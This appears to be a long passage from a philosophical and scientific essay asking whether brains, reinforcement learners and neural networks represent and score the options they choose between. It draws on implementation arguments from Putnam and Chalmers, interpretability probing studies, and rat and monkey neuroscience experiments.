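People regularly trade off food, money, safety and friendship. In *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, Sripada (2026) calls one argument for a shared scale the "How else?" argument. A brain that stored a separate rule for each pair of 20 goods would need 190 rules, and it would have to revise 19 of them whenever one good got better or worse. With a common scale, it would need only 20 values and would change just one. The commentary *Representations of Value in the Brain* (2015) states that internally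 consistent choices require a single scale.

This is a good reason to expect something like values where people choose consistently among many goods, but a weaker reason to expect them everywhere. People's choices are often inconsistent, and a heuristic such as "cheaper first, then larger" can rank any number of flats without storing a rule for each pair.

Another reply is that policy learners do use values, but only while they learn. Suppose a rat has to cross a cold puddle, a reward of −1, to reach food, a reward of 10. If it learned only from the immediate result of crossing, it would learn to stay put. A policy-gradient learner has to credit the crossing with the total reward, starting with the puddle, which is 9. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, point out that this total is an estimate of the action's value. They call the estimate "volatile"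 because the learner uses it to adjust the policy and then discards it. They think researchers have overlooked this partly because experiments often use tasks in which each action affects only the next reward, so reward and value are the same.

Sripada argues similarly that the total has to combine the cold and the food on one scale, so a common currency operates during learning even if the animal doesn't use it when it acts. This seems right, and it makes "value-free" a misleading name. But the rat calculates the 9 after it has crossed, and only for the action it took. It hasn't compared crossing with staying put, so the estimate doesn't show that the rat weighed its options before it moved.

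Sripada also argues that people use value to decide which heuristic to apply. In experiments he cites, people learned which strategies suited which problems. A model in which they weighed each strategy's expected accuracy against the time it took fitted their behaviour better than simpler models did. On this account, people evaluate strategies and then use the chosen one to pick an option, such as a flat. Sripada concedes that someone using a heuristic doesn't choose directly based on the options' values.

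The policy-gradient learner's preferences count as evaluations in the weak sense used here, because they are scores on which its choice depends. Before it chooses, the learner has a separate number for each action, including the one it doesn't take. If an experimenter raises the preference for B well above the preference for A, the learner will nearly always choose B. However, the preferences don't estimate reward, and they don't reliably rank the actions either, since the actor in the juice example gave 1 to one action and 0 to another that was just as good.

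The case for choosing without *values*, in Hayden and Niv's sense, is therefore much stronger than the case for choosing without any scores. Many policy learners still score their options, but a system like the steering program computes a single output and has no separate number for each alternative.

### Which observations would separate the two accounts?

The devaluation test doesn't help much here, because a preference for pressing, like a cached value, stays the same until the animal presses again.

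Comparing options that a person learned about separately is more informative. Hayden and Niv describe an experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues (2015), in which people learned to choose between two options that sometimes gave a reward, and separately between two that sometimes gave a punishment. Suppose the options in the first pair win a point 75% and 25% of the time, and those in the second pair lose a point 25% and 75% of the time. The worse option in the first pair is worth +0.25 on average and the better option in the second pair is worth −0.25, so a value learner should prefer the option from the first pair. But people given this kind of choice tended to take the option from the second pair. Policy learning explains why, since they had learned to avoid the option from the first pair and choose the one from the second.

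This result rules out a learner that estimates rewards on one fixed scale, but not one that scores each option relative to the average for its pair. That learner would give the worse rewarding option 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 and the better punishing option −0.25 + 0.5 = +0.25, so it would make the same mistake.

Researchers can also fit both kinds of model to the course of learning. In *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, Coddington and colleagues (2023) did this with nine mice learning to collect a reward that followed a signal after a delay. The policy-learning model fitted the animals' behaviour significantly better than the other model, which had the same number of adjustable parameters. The mice weren't choosing between two goods, though, so this is better evidence about how animals acquire a skill than about how they compare options.

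Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test for value in the brain. If two pictures each promise 0.1 ml of juice, showing them together for the first time should produce about the same activity in value neurons as one picture that promises 0.2 ml. We would not expect neurons that only identify each picture to respond this way. As far as Hayden and Niv knew, nobody had run this test.

A similar test would work on behaviour. Suppose the two learners from the earlier example can no longer choose A, and an experimenter offers them a choice between B and a sure reward of 0.9. The value learner can take the 0.9 immediately, because its estimate for B is 0.8. The policy-gradient learner has only a preference of about −4 for B. It can't work out from this whether 0.9 is better or worse, so it has to try both.

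## Whether the structure lies in the system or in the observer's mapping

To find out whether a machine stores scores for its options, a researcher must decide which of its physical states count as scores. The four views first disagree about how much freedom the researcher has in this choice. Someone who thinks a useful ascription is enough can accept any mapping from states to scores that helps predict the system. A realist needs the scores to be in the system whether or not anyone looks for them. Too much freedom is therefore a problem for the realist, because it lets an observer map almost anything to anything. Barta raised this worry about the pebble, and philosophers have worked out in detail how to construct such a mapping.

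### A rock that weighs two options

The best-known version is in an appendix to Hilary Putnam's *Representation and Reality* (1988). Chalmers's *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) quotes it at length. A *finite-state automaton* is a machine with a limited number of states and a rule that determines which state follows each one. Putnam assumed that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it slightly.

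Putnam considered an object between 12:00 and 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. He defined A as all the physical states the object passes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes, and B as those of the second, fourth and sixth. Under these definitions, the object goes through the automaton's sequence, ABABABA. The same method works for any sequence, so Putnam concluded that every ordinary object implements every automaton of this kind. John Searle argued in 1990 that, under the right interpretation, his wall was running the word processor WordStar.

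We can do the same with a program that scores two options and takes the better one. We label the rock's complete physical states at four successive minutes r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄.

| Time | State of the rock | First mapping | Second mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | r₁ | No scores yet | No scores yet |
| 12:01 | r₂ | Left scores 5 | Left scores 5 |
| 12:02 | r₃ | Left scores 5, right scores 3 | Left scores 5, right scores 8 |
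| 12:03 | r₄ | Choose left | Choose right |

Under the first mapping, the rock has a state for each option, scores both before it chooses, and takes the higher-scoring one. Under the second, the same rock chooses the other option at the same times.

Dennett could reject both mappings because they need a separate entry for every moment and so don't shorten the record of what the rock did. But that objection is only about the description, and a realist also wants to know what the rock itself lacks.

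### What the rock would have done

Chalmers replied that Putnam had matched only one run of the automaton. An automaton also has rules for states it never enters on that run, and a system that implements it has to follow those rules too. The program in the first mapping would choose right if right scored 8. To implement the program, the rock must have a state that stands for "left scores 5, right scores 8", and if it were in that state, it would have to go next to one that stands for "choose right". Putnam's construction provides neither the state nor the transition. Even the steps the rock did take were unreliable, since a gust of wind at 12:02 might have sent it into a state that isn't in the table.

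Chalmers then showed that a rock meets this objection if it has a clock and a dial. A clock is any part that reliably passes through a series of states, and a dial is any part that stays however someone sets it, such as a mark on the surface. Suppose the dial is at 1 during the actual run. We can let "clock at 1, dial at 2" stand for "left scores 5, right scores 8", and let every later clock state with the dial at 2 stand for "choose right". Then if the rock were in the first of these states, it would go on to a state that stands for "choose right". We can add dial settings until we have covered every state of the program.

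Automata that receive inputs are harder for a physical system to implement, because the system has to be able to respond correctly even to inputs that never arrive. But Chalmers found that a system with a dial and a complete record of its past inputs implements every automaton that would give the same outputs as the system for the same inputs. For example, a machine that always prints 0, if it has a dial and a record of its inputs, counts as implementing a machine that works out whether each number is prime and then prints 0 either way. By the same reasoning, the lane-keeping program would count as scoring every angle of the steering wheel if it had a dial and a record of the car's positions.

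Chalmers concluded that these automata are the wrong kind of description because their states have no parts. He proposed a *combinatorial state automaton*, whose state consists of several parts that can vary independently. Each part has to correspond to a separate region of the physical system.

For the two-option program, one region would hold the score for left, another the score for right, and a third the choice. If the scores run from 0 to 9, there are 100 combinations, and the third region has to respond correctly to all of them. We could put the second region into the state that stands for 8, leave the first at 5, and check whether the third changes to "right". A chess program passes this kind of test, as it did when the programmer replaced a −5 with a 3. We have no reason to expect three regions of a rock to pass it.

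### What critics think survives

Some false implementations still meet Chalmers's conditions. Suppose a system has three parts, and at each step every part copies all three and the latest input. Each part then contains the system's whole history, so an observer can again assign whatever meaning the automaton requires. But each part roughly triples in size at every step, reaching about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after 100 steps, so no physically realistic system could do this for long. Chalmers still thought such a system shouldn't count as an implementation. He suggested requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but left the details open.

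Chalmers's conditions may also exclude too much. A computer can move a number from one part of its memory to another while it works, so the number has no fixed region of its own. He suggested a weaker kind of independence might be enough.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defended a more modest result than Putnam's. He argued that over a limited time, every open system implements the *trace* of an automaton's run, which is the sequence of states the automaton actually passes through. Chalmers had already accepted that the rock reproduces a trace, so he and Bishop disagree about whether anything beyond the trace matters. Chalmers mentions a puzzle from the philosopher Tim Maudlin, who asked whether blocking a connection in an idle part of a system could really change what the system is experiencing at that moment.

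This question is hard to answer for consciousness but easier for evaluation, because evaluation requires the choice to depend on the scores. If a system is choosing between going left and going right, and we cut the only connection through which the score for going right could affect the choice, the system will go left however high that score is. It may pass through the same states on this occasion as it would have with the connection intact, but it is no longer comparing the two options.

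Shagrir raised a different problem, arguing that the available theories of implementation, including Chalmers's, allow one system to implement several complex automata at once. Chalmers accepted that a system can implement more than one. This is harmless if the descriptions differ only in their units or in whether higher or lower scores are better. It would be more serious if a system implemented both an automaton that compares options and one that doesn't, and nothing showed which one explained its choices.

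### When the decoder does the work

Researchers who study trained networks meet a practical version of Putnam's problem, because a flexible decoder can find things that the network never computed.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can do by itself. They studied ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers, and used probes to predict from these numbers whether the word was a noun, a verb or one of 43 other categories. They then created a *control task* by assigning each word a random category that stayed the same in every sentence. For example, "dog" might always be labelled a verb and "ran" a preposition. Because the labels are random, the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label.

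Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the two tasks its *selectivity*:

| Probe | Accuracy on real categories | Accuracy on random categories | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units beat the weighted sum by only a tenth of a percentage point on the real task, but by more than 21 points on the meaningless task. Its high accuracy on the real task is therefore weak evidence that ELMo had already sorted words into categories.

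They also compared ELMo with an untrained network, which received the same information about each word but combined it using random weights. The weighted sum identified the real categories almost equally well from both, with 96.3% accuracy from the untrained network and 96.6% from ELMo's second layer. But its accuracy on the random categories was 75.7% from the untrained network and only 65.2% from ELMo. Individual words were harder to tell apart in ELMo's second layer, yet the probe identified nouns and verbs just as well, so it must have been relying on something that ELMo had learned about how words are used.

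Control tasks have become a standard check, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends them, but they have weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one label in the control task, so the best strategy there is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one type of probe got 74% of the random labels right, which made it look unselective, although another test in the same paper had suggested the opposite. A probe might do well on random labels because the network makes words easy to identify, not because the probe itself is powerful.

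A control works best if it preserves the shortcut the researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a language model's written reasoning would work when patched. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting a state's position. The control shuffled the labels "worked" and "failed" among states from the same position, which preserved this shortcut. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

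We could use a similar control for the rat at the fork. A decoder that seems to read the value of the right arm may only be detecting the coming turn, since the rat usually turns right when that arm holds more food. The experimenter can shuffle the values among trials on which the rat turned the same way and train a second decoder on the shuffled values. If it does as well as the first, there is no evidence that the neurons carry any information about value beyond what the turn reflects.

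### Information that the system ignores

Even a selective probe can't show that a network uses the information it holds. Suppose a network chooses between two doors after reading the value of the prize behind each. During training, the prize behind door B was always worth 5, so the network learned to take door A whenever the prize there was worth more than 5. One unit still encodes the value of B's prize but doesn't affect the choice.

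If an experimenter varies B's prize, the simplest possible decoder can read the prize's value perfectly from this unit, even when the network takes A. But if the experimenter changes the unit's activity from 5 to 50, the network still makes the same choice.

Removing the information, as Harding's test for use requires, would also show that the unit plays no part in the choice. Yanai Elazar and colleagues (2021) called one version of this approach *amnesic probing*. Interventions also apply Chalmers's reply to Putnam, because they show what the system does in states it would not otherwise have entered.

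### Matching an algorithm to a network

According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), a network implements an algorithm when we can match the algorithm's variables with parts of the network's activity so that changing a variable and changing the matching part always have corresponding effects.

One example is a network that looks at two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or both contain different ones. The obvious algorithm works out whether the objects in each pair match, and then compares the two answers. Researchers could not find a separate group of units for each answer, and each was spread over several units. They could separate the answers by simply rotating the coordinates they used to describe the activity, much as one could describe places on a map by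 how far north-east and north-west they are instead of north and east.

Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on which changes of description we allow. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) investigates what happens if we allow any reversible change.

This kind of experiment adds a translation step to activation patching. The researcher translates the network's activity into new coordinates, patches only the coordinates that supposedly hold one variable, and translates the result back. The test succeeds if the network then gives the same answer as the algorithm does after the corresponding change. The percentage of tests that succeed, called the *interchange intervention accuracy*, measures how well the network matches the algorithm.

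Sutter and colleagues proved that, under a few conditions, any algorithm that solves a task can be perfectly matched to any network that solves it, if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complicated. It must be possible to list the inputs, even if the list is infinite. Different inputs must produce different activity in every layer, and some activity in each layer must lead to each possible answer. The network must also be big enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.

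We can see roughly why this works in a network that picks the door with the larger prize but has only memorised the right door for each pair of prizes. When the prizes are 5 and 3, they produce a unique activity pattern in the network. The mapping can detect this pattern and write "A scores 5" in one coordinate and "B scores 3" in another. The researcher then replaces the 3 with an 8 from another run. To translate back, the mapping looks up an activity pattern that makes the network choose B. The network behaves just as if it had compared the scores 5 and 8, but the comparison happened in the mapping.

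This is Putnam's trick again, and this time the false match passes intervention tests.

The proof shows only that a perfect translation exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one from examples. On the task with two pairs of objects, their most flexible translations reached over 80% accuracy in networks with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%. In another task, a language model has to supply "Juana" in sentences where Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The proposed algorithm has a variable for whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned. Flexible translations matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained language models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million adjustable numbers, even though those models couldn't do the task at all.

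The results were more informative when Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear translations, which include rotations. With that restriction, the match in the largest model was close to perfect only after full training, and it improved at roughly the same rate as the model's performance.

The other restriction was to test the translation on people's names that had not appeared while it was being learned. The flexible translation then failed on the untrained model but still worked perfectly on the trained one. Testing on new sentences had not revealed this difference because they contained the same names as the sentences used for learning, and the translation had apparently memorised facts about those names.

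Neither restriction fully solves the problem. Some networks store information in ways that a linear translation can't separate. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks that repeat a sequence of symbols, in which the direction of the activity stands for a symbol and its size stands for the symbol's place in the sequence. A researcher who allows only linear translations may miss a real representation, while one who allows every translation will find representations everywhere. Sutter and colleagues call this the "non-linear representation dilemma" and say that they know of no principled way to decide how complex a translation to allow. Their experiment with new names suggests that we may not have to decide before seeing any evidence, since testing a translation on new cases can show whether it works only on familiar ones.

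### A microprocessor that neuroscientists could examine

We could avoid elaborate mappings and use only standard methods. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether this would be enough by applying common neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers understand completely. Versions of this chip ran the Apple I and an early Atari games console. A simulation let them record and change all 3,510 transistors they studied while the chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

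They first disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each of the three games still produced its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling any one of another 186 stopped only one game. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two digits, that happened to matter for that game, though a neuroscientist might wrongly conclude that some of them were Donkey Kong transistors.

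The activity of some transistors was closely related to the brightness of the most recently drawn pixel, as the activity of some neurons is to what an animal sees. Jonas and Kording knew that the five transistors they showed as examples had no direct role in setting the brightness. The relation probably arose because both the picture and the calculations changed from one stage of the game to another. A neuron could seem to track the value of an option for a similar reason.

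Another method, *Granger causality*, checks whether past activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another. It correctly found that the registers, which store numbers temporarily, affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. But when the chip ran Pitfall, the method missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of these closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Those signals are real, but finding them doesn't explain how the chip computes.

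The methods missed the chip's basic cycle, in which it fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers.

A microprocessor differs from a brain, and Jonas and Kording had theirs only start the games, not play them. Still, it should have been easier to understand than a brain, because it has only one type of transistor and behaves identically each time. They intervened by disabling transistors, but they had no specific hypothesis for these interventions to test. They suggest that they could have looked for an adder if they had known that chips contain them. If a circuit is an adder, raising one of its inputs by 2 should raise its output by 2, whichever game is running.

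If disabling some neurons stops a rat from choosing well between the arms of a maze, those neurons may have held the arms' scores, or they may just have kept the rat awake. Changing the activity thought to encode one arm's score would be a much more informative test.

### Working rules

These cases suggest some rules for anyone who looks for options and scores inside a system.

A researcher can *fix the mapping beforehand* by using one set of trials to decide which activity stands for "the right arm is worth two pellets", then keeping that decision for all later trials. The mapping for the ordinary rock fails this test because nobody could have written it down until the rock had passed through its four states, and it has no entry for 12:04. A rock with a reliable clock could still pass, so this rule is not enough on its own.

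Researchers should limit how complicated the mapping can be. They should choose the limit before seeing the results, or report how the results change as the limit rises. If a weighted sum finds a match in a trained network but not in an untrained one, that is good evidence that the structure lies in the trained network. If the match appears only with a very flexible mapping, researchers should check whether the same kind of mapping also succeeds on an untrained network or on random labels.

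*The mapping can be tested on new cases and interventions.* The new cases have to differ from the old ones in any detail the mapping might be overfitted to, as the new names did. For the network with two doors, we could learn the mapping from some pairs of prizes, then patch B's supposed score on other pairs to see whether the choice still follows the scores.

One test is to compare a decoder that uses the system's activity with the same kind of decoder given only the inputs. Suppose a simple decoder uses a chess network's activity to predict the opponent's best reply, and is right 80% of the time. If the same kind of decoder is right only 30% of the time when given just the board, the network has probably done much of the computation needed to find the reply. If it is also right 80% of the time from the board, the decoder may be finding the reply itself. Similarly, a probe that predicts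 a language model's later words might be working them out from the text so far.

The last comparison makes sense only if both decoders are limited, since a powerful enough decoder could predict the reply perfectly from the board alone. The network computes everything about the position from the board, so its activity can't contain more information about the reply than the board does. The comparison therefore measures how much of the calculation the network has already done, rather than how much information it has.

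## Whether brains represent the options they do not take

When a rat stops at a fork in a maze and turns its head one way and then the other, it seems to be considering both arms. To test this impression, neuroscientists first work out which brain activity goes with which place as the rat runs around the maze. They then apply the same mapping to its brain activity at the fork and see whether that activity corresponds to places other than the fork.

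### Decoding a position

The hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation, contains *place cells*, neurons that each fire mainly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings. Once researchers know how fast each cell fires in each place, they can calculate which place would make a given brief burst of activity most likely.

Suppose we record three place cells, one for the stem of the maze, one for the left arm and one for the right arm. Each fires 20 times a second in its own region and once a second elsewhere. In a tenth of a second, we expect two spikes from the cell for the rat's region and 0.1 from each of the others. A decoder starts with equal probabilities for the three regions. If the left-arm cell then fires once and the other two are silent, the decoder gives the left arm a probability of 91%, or 99.5% if the cell fires twice. These probabilities are the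 same even if the rat is standing on the stem.

The decoded position is then "ahead of the animal", meaning a place the rat would reach if it kept going. "Ahead" refers to location, not time. The same spikes could be part of a plan to go left or a memory of having gone left a minute ago.

Researchers normally check a decoder by comparing its answer with the rat's true position, but that doesn't work when the finding is that the two differ. *On the use of cognitive maps* (Johnson, 2008) suggests checking whether the cells' activity is consistent. If most of the cells for the left arm fire together, the brain is probably representing the left arm. If only one of them fires, or cells for scattered places fire at once, the activity may just be noise. This check matters because, with only three cells, a single stray spike was enough to produce a confident answer.

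### Down one arm and then the other

Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, reported that when rats paused at a fork, the position decoded from their neural activity moved ahead of them, first down one arm and then down the other. The experiments used two mazes. In one, the food stayed on the same side for a whole session, and a rat that took a wrong turn at the last fork had to travel more than three metres before it could try again. In the other, a tone on each lap indicated which side had food.

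The experiment was small, with 237 neurons from three rats in four sessions. Johnson calculates that the sweeps lasted 0.15 seconds on average and took up about 9% of the rats' time at the fork. In all four sessions, the decoded position was more often ahead of the rat than behind it. At any moment it was nearly always in only one arm, so the activity wasn't just spreading forwards into both arms at once. The sweeps tended to go the way the rat was moving, but some went left while the rat moved right.

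The sweeps also changed with practice. In the maze where the food stayed on one side, the sweeps went down both arms on early laps, then became rarer in the unrewarded arm, and finally became rarer altogether. In the maze with the tone, where either arm might be correct on the next lap, they kept going down both. We would expect this if the rats stopped considering an arm once they had no reason to take it. However, the rats in the first maze also paused for less time as they learned, so the decline in sweeps may be part of a broader change in how they ran.

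These results meet the realist's requirement that a system have a different state for each option, including the one it doesn't take. The states also occur before the rat turns. It is less certain that they occur before the choice is fixed, because a rat could decide while still standing at the fork. To find out, an experimenter would have to change something during the pause and see whether the rat still turned the same way. Johnson and Redish only recorded brain activity. The sweeps also contain nothing that looks like a score for either arm.

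### Alternating eight times a second

In *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, Kay, Chung and colleagues (2020) found a faster and more regular pattern in a much larger set of recordings, from 1,756 neurons in 12 rats. The rats ran up the middle of a forked maze and had to choose the left or right arm from memory.

As a rat moves, activity in its hippocampus rises and falls about eight times a second, a pattern called the *theta rhythm*. Kay and colleagues found pairs of cells that took turns, with a cell for the left arm of the maze firing on one cycle and a cell for the right arm firing on the next. When they decoded position from the whole population of cells, the decoded position sometimes alternated between the left and right arms for half a second or more. This could happen while the rat was running fast without turning its head.

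Some of this alternation would happen by chance. If the brain picked an arm at random on each cycle, four cycles in a row would alternate perfectly one time in eight. The researchers shuffled the order of the cycles 10,000 times, and only 0.34% of the shuffles had as much alternation as the real data. They also tested each of the 141 alternating periods separately, and 93 were unlikely to be due to chance.

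The alternation was stronger when a choice was coming up. The researchers measured it in single cells on a scale from −1, for a cell that fires only on neighbouring cycles, to 1, for a cell that fires only on every other cycle. In CA3, the part of the hippocampus that Johnson and Redish recorded from, the median was 0.05 as rats approached the fork and −0.16 as they came back from it. The difference is modest, but it is in the direction we would expect if the rats were considering their options.

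The decoded arm did not reliably predict which arm the rat then took. This isn't evidence against the rat having weighed both arms, since a chess program also records moves it will reject. But the result leaves us without any evidence that the alternation affects the choice.

Activity on a slower timescale does predict the choice. In *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, rats ran up a stem that led to both arms, and activity in the hippocampus and in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, predicted which way they would go well above chance. The hippocampus may therefore carry both a forecast of the rat's own turn, like the forecast that pointed the robot's camera, and a fast alternation between the two arms. According to *Skipping ahead* (Robinson and Brandon, 2021), the prefrontal cortex also represents future paths on alternating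 theta cycles, so the fast pattern isn't unique to the hippocampus.

Another result makes it harder to interpret the alternation as a list of options. Kay and colleagues found that the hippocampus also switched between representing the direction in which the rat was heading and the opposite one. This evidence was more uneven. Only 767 of 12,147 such periods passed the individual test, although the overall pattern was very unlikely to be chance. A rat running towards a fork could turn round, but we have no particular reason to think it was considering that. The review *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus* suggests that such activity represents possibilities in general, rather than mainly the animal's past or future. If so, the hippocampus could represent the left arm without representing the option of going there, just as a chess program mostly represents moves it couldn't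 make now.

### Plans or memories?

The hippocampus also represents distant places during *replay*. When a rat pauses to eat or rest, its place cells often fire in the order they would if the rat were running a route, but many times faster. Replay usually occurs with brief bursts of high-frequency activity called sharp-wave ripples. Several studies found that rats replayed the route they were about to take, which suggested that they were planning it.

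Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan*, tested this on four rats in an eight-arm maze. Only one arm gave a large reward. After the rat had collected 4 to 15 rewards there, the large reward moved to a different arm without any signal, and the rat had to search for it. Before each choice, the rat had to wait in the central area, which gave it time to plan. The researchers decoded replay from all the recorded spikes, without sorting them into single neurons.

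If replay were random, each arm would get 12.5% of it. While the rats were searching, the previous goal got about 20%, even though it no longer held a reward and the rats weren't about to visit it. The arm they were about to choose got slightly more than 12.5% in two of the four rats. Arms the rats hadn't visited recently also got more replay than those they had just left.

Replay also didn't seem to guide the rats in less obvious ways, such as by warning them off the old goal. They were no more or less likely to visit that goal after replaying it. Even after learning where the new goal was, they sometimes went to the wrong arm, but less replay of the correct arm did not explain these mistakes. A statistical model based on how often the rat had replayed each important arm was barely better than chance at telling correct trials from mistakes.

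On many trials the rats never replayed the arm they then chose, which is the most damaging finding for the planning account. If replay represented the options a rat was choosing between, it would have to include the one the rat chose, even if it also included many that the rat rejected. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that replay helps to preserve memories of places where the rat has been well rewarded or that it hasn't visited for a while. They allow that other brain regions might use some replays for planning and ignore the rest, but know of no evidence for this.

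They also suggest that the rats in the earlier studies may have replayed the route because of past rewards at the end of it, and not because they were about to take it. In those experiments, the route that the rat was about to take usually led to a place where it had often found food. In the eight-armed maze, replay of the current goal became consistently more common only after the rat had collected about five rewards there.

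This shows that a brain can represent an available option just before a choice for reasons unrelated to choosing. It doesn't show that the sweeps at a fork are memories too, since they occur during the theta rhythm, and Johnson looked for sharp-wave ripples at the fork and found none. But the sweeps might also be unrelated to choosing, and we can't rule that out until someone shows that changing them changes what the rat does.

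### One reach or two?

Experiments on monkeys raise the separate question of whether the brain represents two options at once or only seems to because researchers averaged many trials.

The dorsal premotor cortex helps prepare arm movements, and many of its neurons fire most before a reach in a particular direction. Cisek and Kalaska (2005), in *Neural correlates of reaching decisions in dorsal premotor cortex*, showed monkeys two possible targets and later gave a cue that identified the right one. While the monkeys waited, 43% of the direction-sensitive neurons involved in the task fired if either target was near their preferred direction. As a group, the neurons seemed to carry two signals, one for each reach, until the cue identified the right target.

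Studies like this recorded with single electrodes and averaged over trials to reduce noise. To see why this matters, we can imagine a monkey that never plans more than one reach, guessing left on half the trials and right on the other half. We record one neuron that prefers left and one that prefers right, and each fires 20 times a second when both targets are well away from its preferred direction.

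| | Left neuron (spikes per second) | Right neuron (spikes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Trials on which the monkey plans left | 50 | 10 |
| Trials on which the monkey plans right | 10 | 50 |
| Average of all these trials | 30 | 30 |
| Every trial, for a monkey that plans both reaches | 30 | 30 |

The averages are the same for both monkeys, and both neurons seem more active than usual, but the two plans appear together only in the average.

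Cisek and Kalaska had a check for this. Each neuron should be above 20 on every trial if the monkey plans both reaches, but on only half of them if it guesses. Dekleva, Kording and Miller (2018), in *Single reach plans in dorsal premotor cortex during a two-target task*, pointed out that a guessing monkey might favour one reach. If it starts by planning right on nine trials out of ten, the right neuron is above 20 on 90% of trials, including most of those on which left turns out to be correct. The left neuron would be quiet on most trials, which should reveal that the monkey is guessing. But when the researchers simulated many neurons and several pairs of targets, the check still wrongly indicated that the monkey had planned both reaches.

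They therefore looked at single trials. They implanted two macaques with arrays of 96 electrodes, which record many neurons at once, and summarised the activity at each moment as a point in a ten-dimensional space. They used trials with one target to find where the points lie when a monkey plans a reach in each direction. Simulations confirmed that if a monkey planned both reaches on a trial with two targets, the points should lie close to the regions for both.

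The recorded points were close to one region or the other. The researchers set a threshold that classified 97% of one monkey's activity and 99% of the other's as a single plan on one-target trials. On two-target trials, the same threshold classified 94% and 97% as a single plan. The simulations suggest that these figures would have been only about 16% and 13% if the monkeys had been planning both reaches. When the researchers averaged the same recordings over trials, they got the apparent pair of plans that earlier studies had reported.

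The single plans were also related to what the monkeys did. About a tenth of the two-target trials had no cue, and the monkey could reach for either target. It usually chose the one it had been planning to reach for. When there was a cue, the monkey started moving sooner if it already had a strong plan for the correct target.

Dekleva and colleagues' result shows that averaged recordings can't establish whether a monkey planned one reach or both. Cisek and Kalaska's monkeys may still have planned both, since they were different animals doing a somewhat different task. In Dekleva and colleagues' experiment, the premotor cortex doesn't meet the requirement of a separate state for each option, because on a typical trial it held a plan for only one. Another part of the brain may have kept track of the other target, since the monkeys could switch when the cue indicated it.

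Neither experiment provides much evidence about evaluation. Before the cue appeared, the monkeys had no reason to think one target was better than the other, and afterwards they only had to follow the cue. Similarly, a person guessing which of two doors will open might stand in front of one without having compared them.

### Switching between two offers

In *Decoding subjective decisions from orbitofrontal cortex* (2016), Erin Rich and Joni Wallis describe recordings from two monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes that responds strongly to rewards. The monkeys had learned that different pictures led to rewards of different value, and on each choice trial they picked one of two pictures.

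Rich and Wallis trained a decoder on trials with a single picture to recognise the activity that went with each value. They then applied it moment by moment to individual trials with two pictures. The activity switched back and forth between the states for the value of the picture the monkey would choose and the value of the one it would reject. Decisions were quick when the activity settled early on the value of the chosen picture, and slow when it kept returning to the value of the other.

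This comes closer to weighing options than anything found at the fork in the maze. On a single trial, before the monkey chose, the decoder could identify the rejected option from a state related to that option's value. The decoder was trained only on single pictures, so it can't have learned to expect an alternation. Averaging over many trials would have hidden the switching and shown the two values together, much as averaging produced the two reaches.

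The link with decision time is weaker evidence that the monkeys used these states. A tired or distracted monkey might both decide slowly and have less settled activity in this region, even if another region made the choice. Rich and Wallis only recorded neural activity in this experiment. Whether stimulating or silencing such neurons changes the choice is a separate question, and so is how the activity of single neurons in the region relates to the value of each offer.

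### The reward that the rat missed

Rats also seem to represent rewards they have failed to get. Steiner and Redish (2012), in *The Road Not Taken*, recorded 712 neurons from the orbitofrontal cortex of four rats. In their maze, the first feeder on the left gave banana-flavoured pellets and the first feeder on the right gave fruit-flavoured ones. The rats had to work out whether they would be rewarded for going left, going right or alternating, and the rule changed halfway through each main recording session.

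Of these neurons, 506 responded to food, and many preferred one feeder to the others. Because each feeder had its own place in the maze, the researchers could use a position decoder to tell which reward the activity resembled. When a rat went to the wrong side, the activity at first resembled that side's reward. Over the next few seconds, as it became clear that no food was coming, the activity switched to resembling the other side's reward. On correct laps, it kept resembling the reward on the rat's side. The switch happened while the rat was still waiting at the empty feeder, so leaving didn't cause it. When the researchers shuffled the timing of the spikes, the decoder found much weaker signs of either reward.

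The brain therefore had a state that corresponded to a specific reward the rat could have had but didn't get. This is good evidence that the brain represented an alternative, but the state appeared after the choice, so it can't have contributed to that choice.

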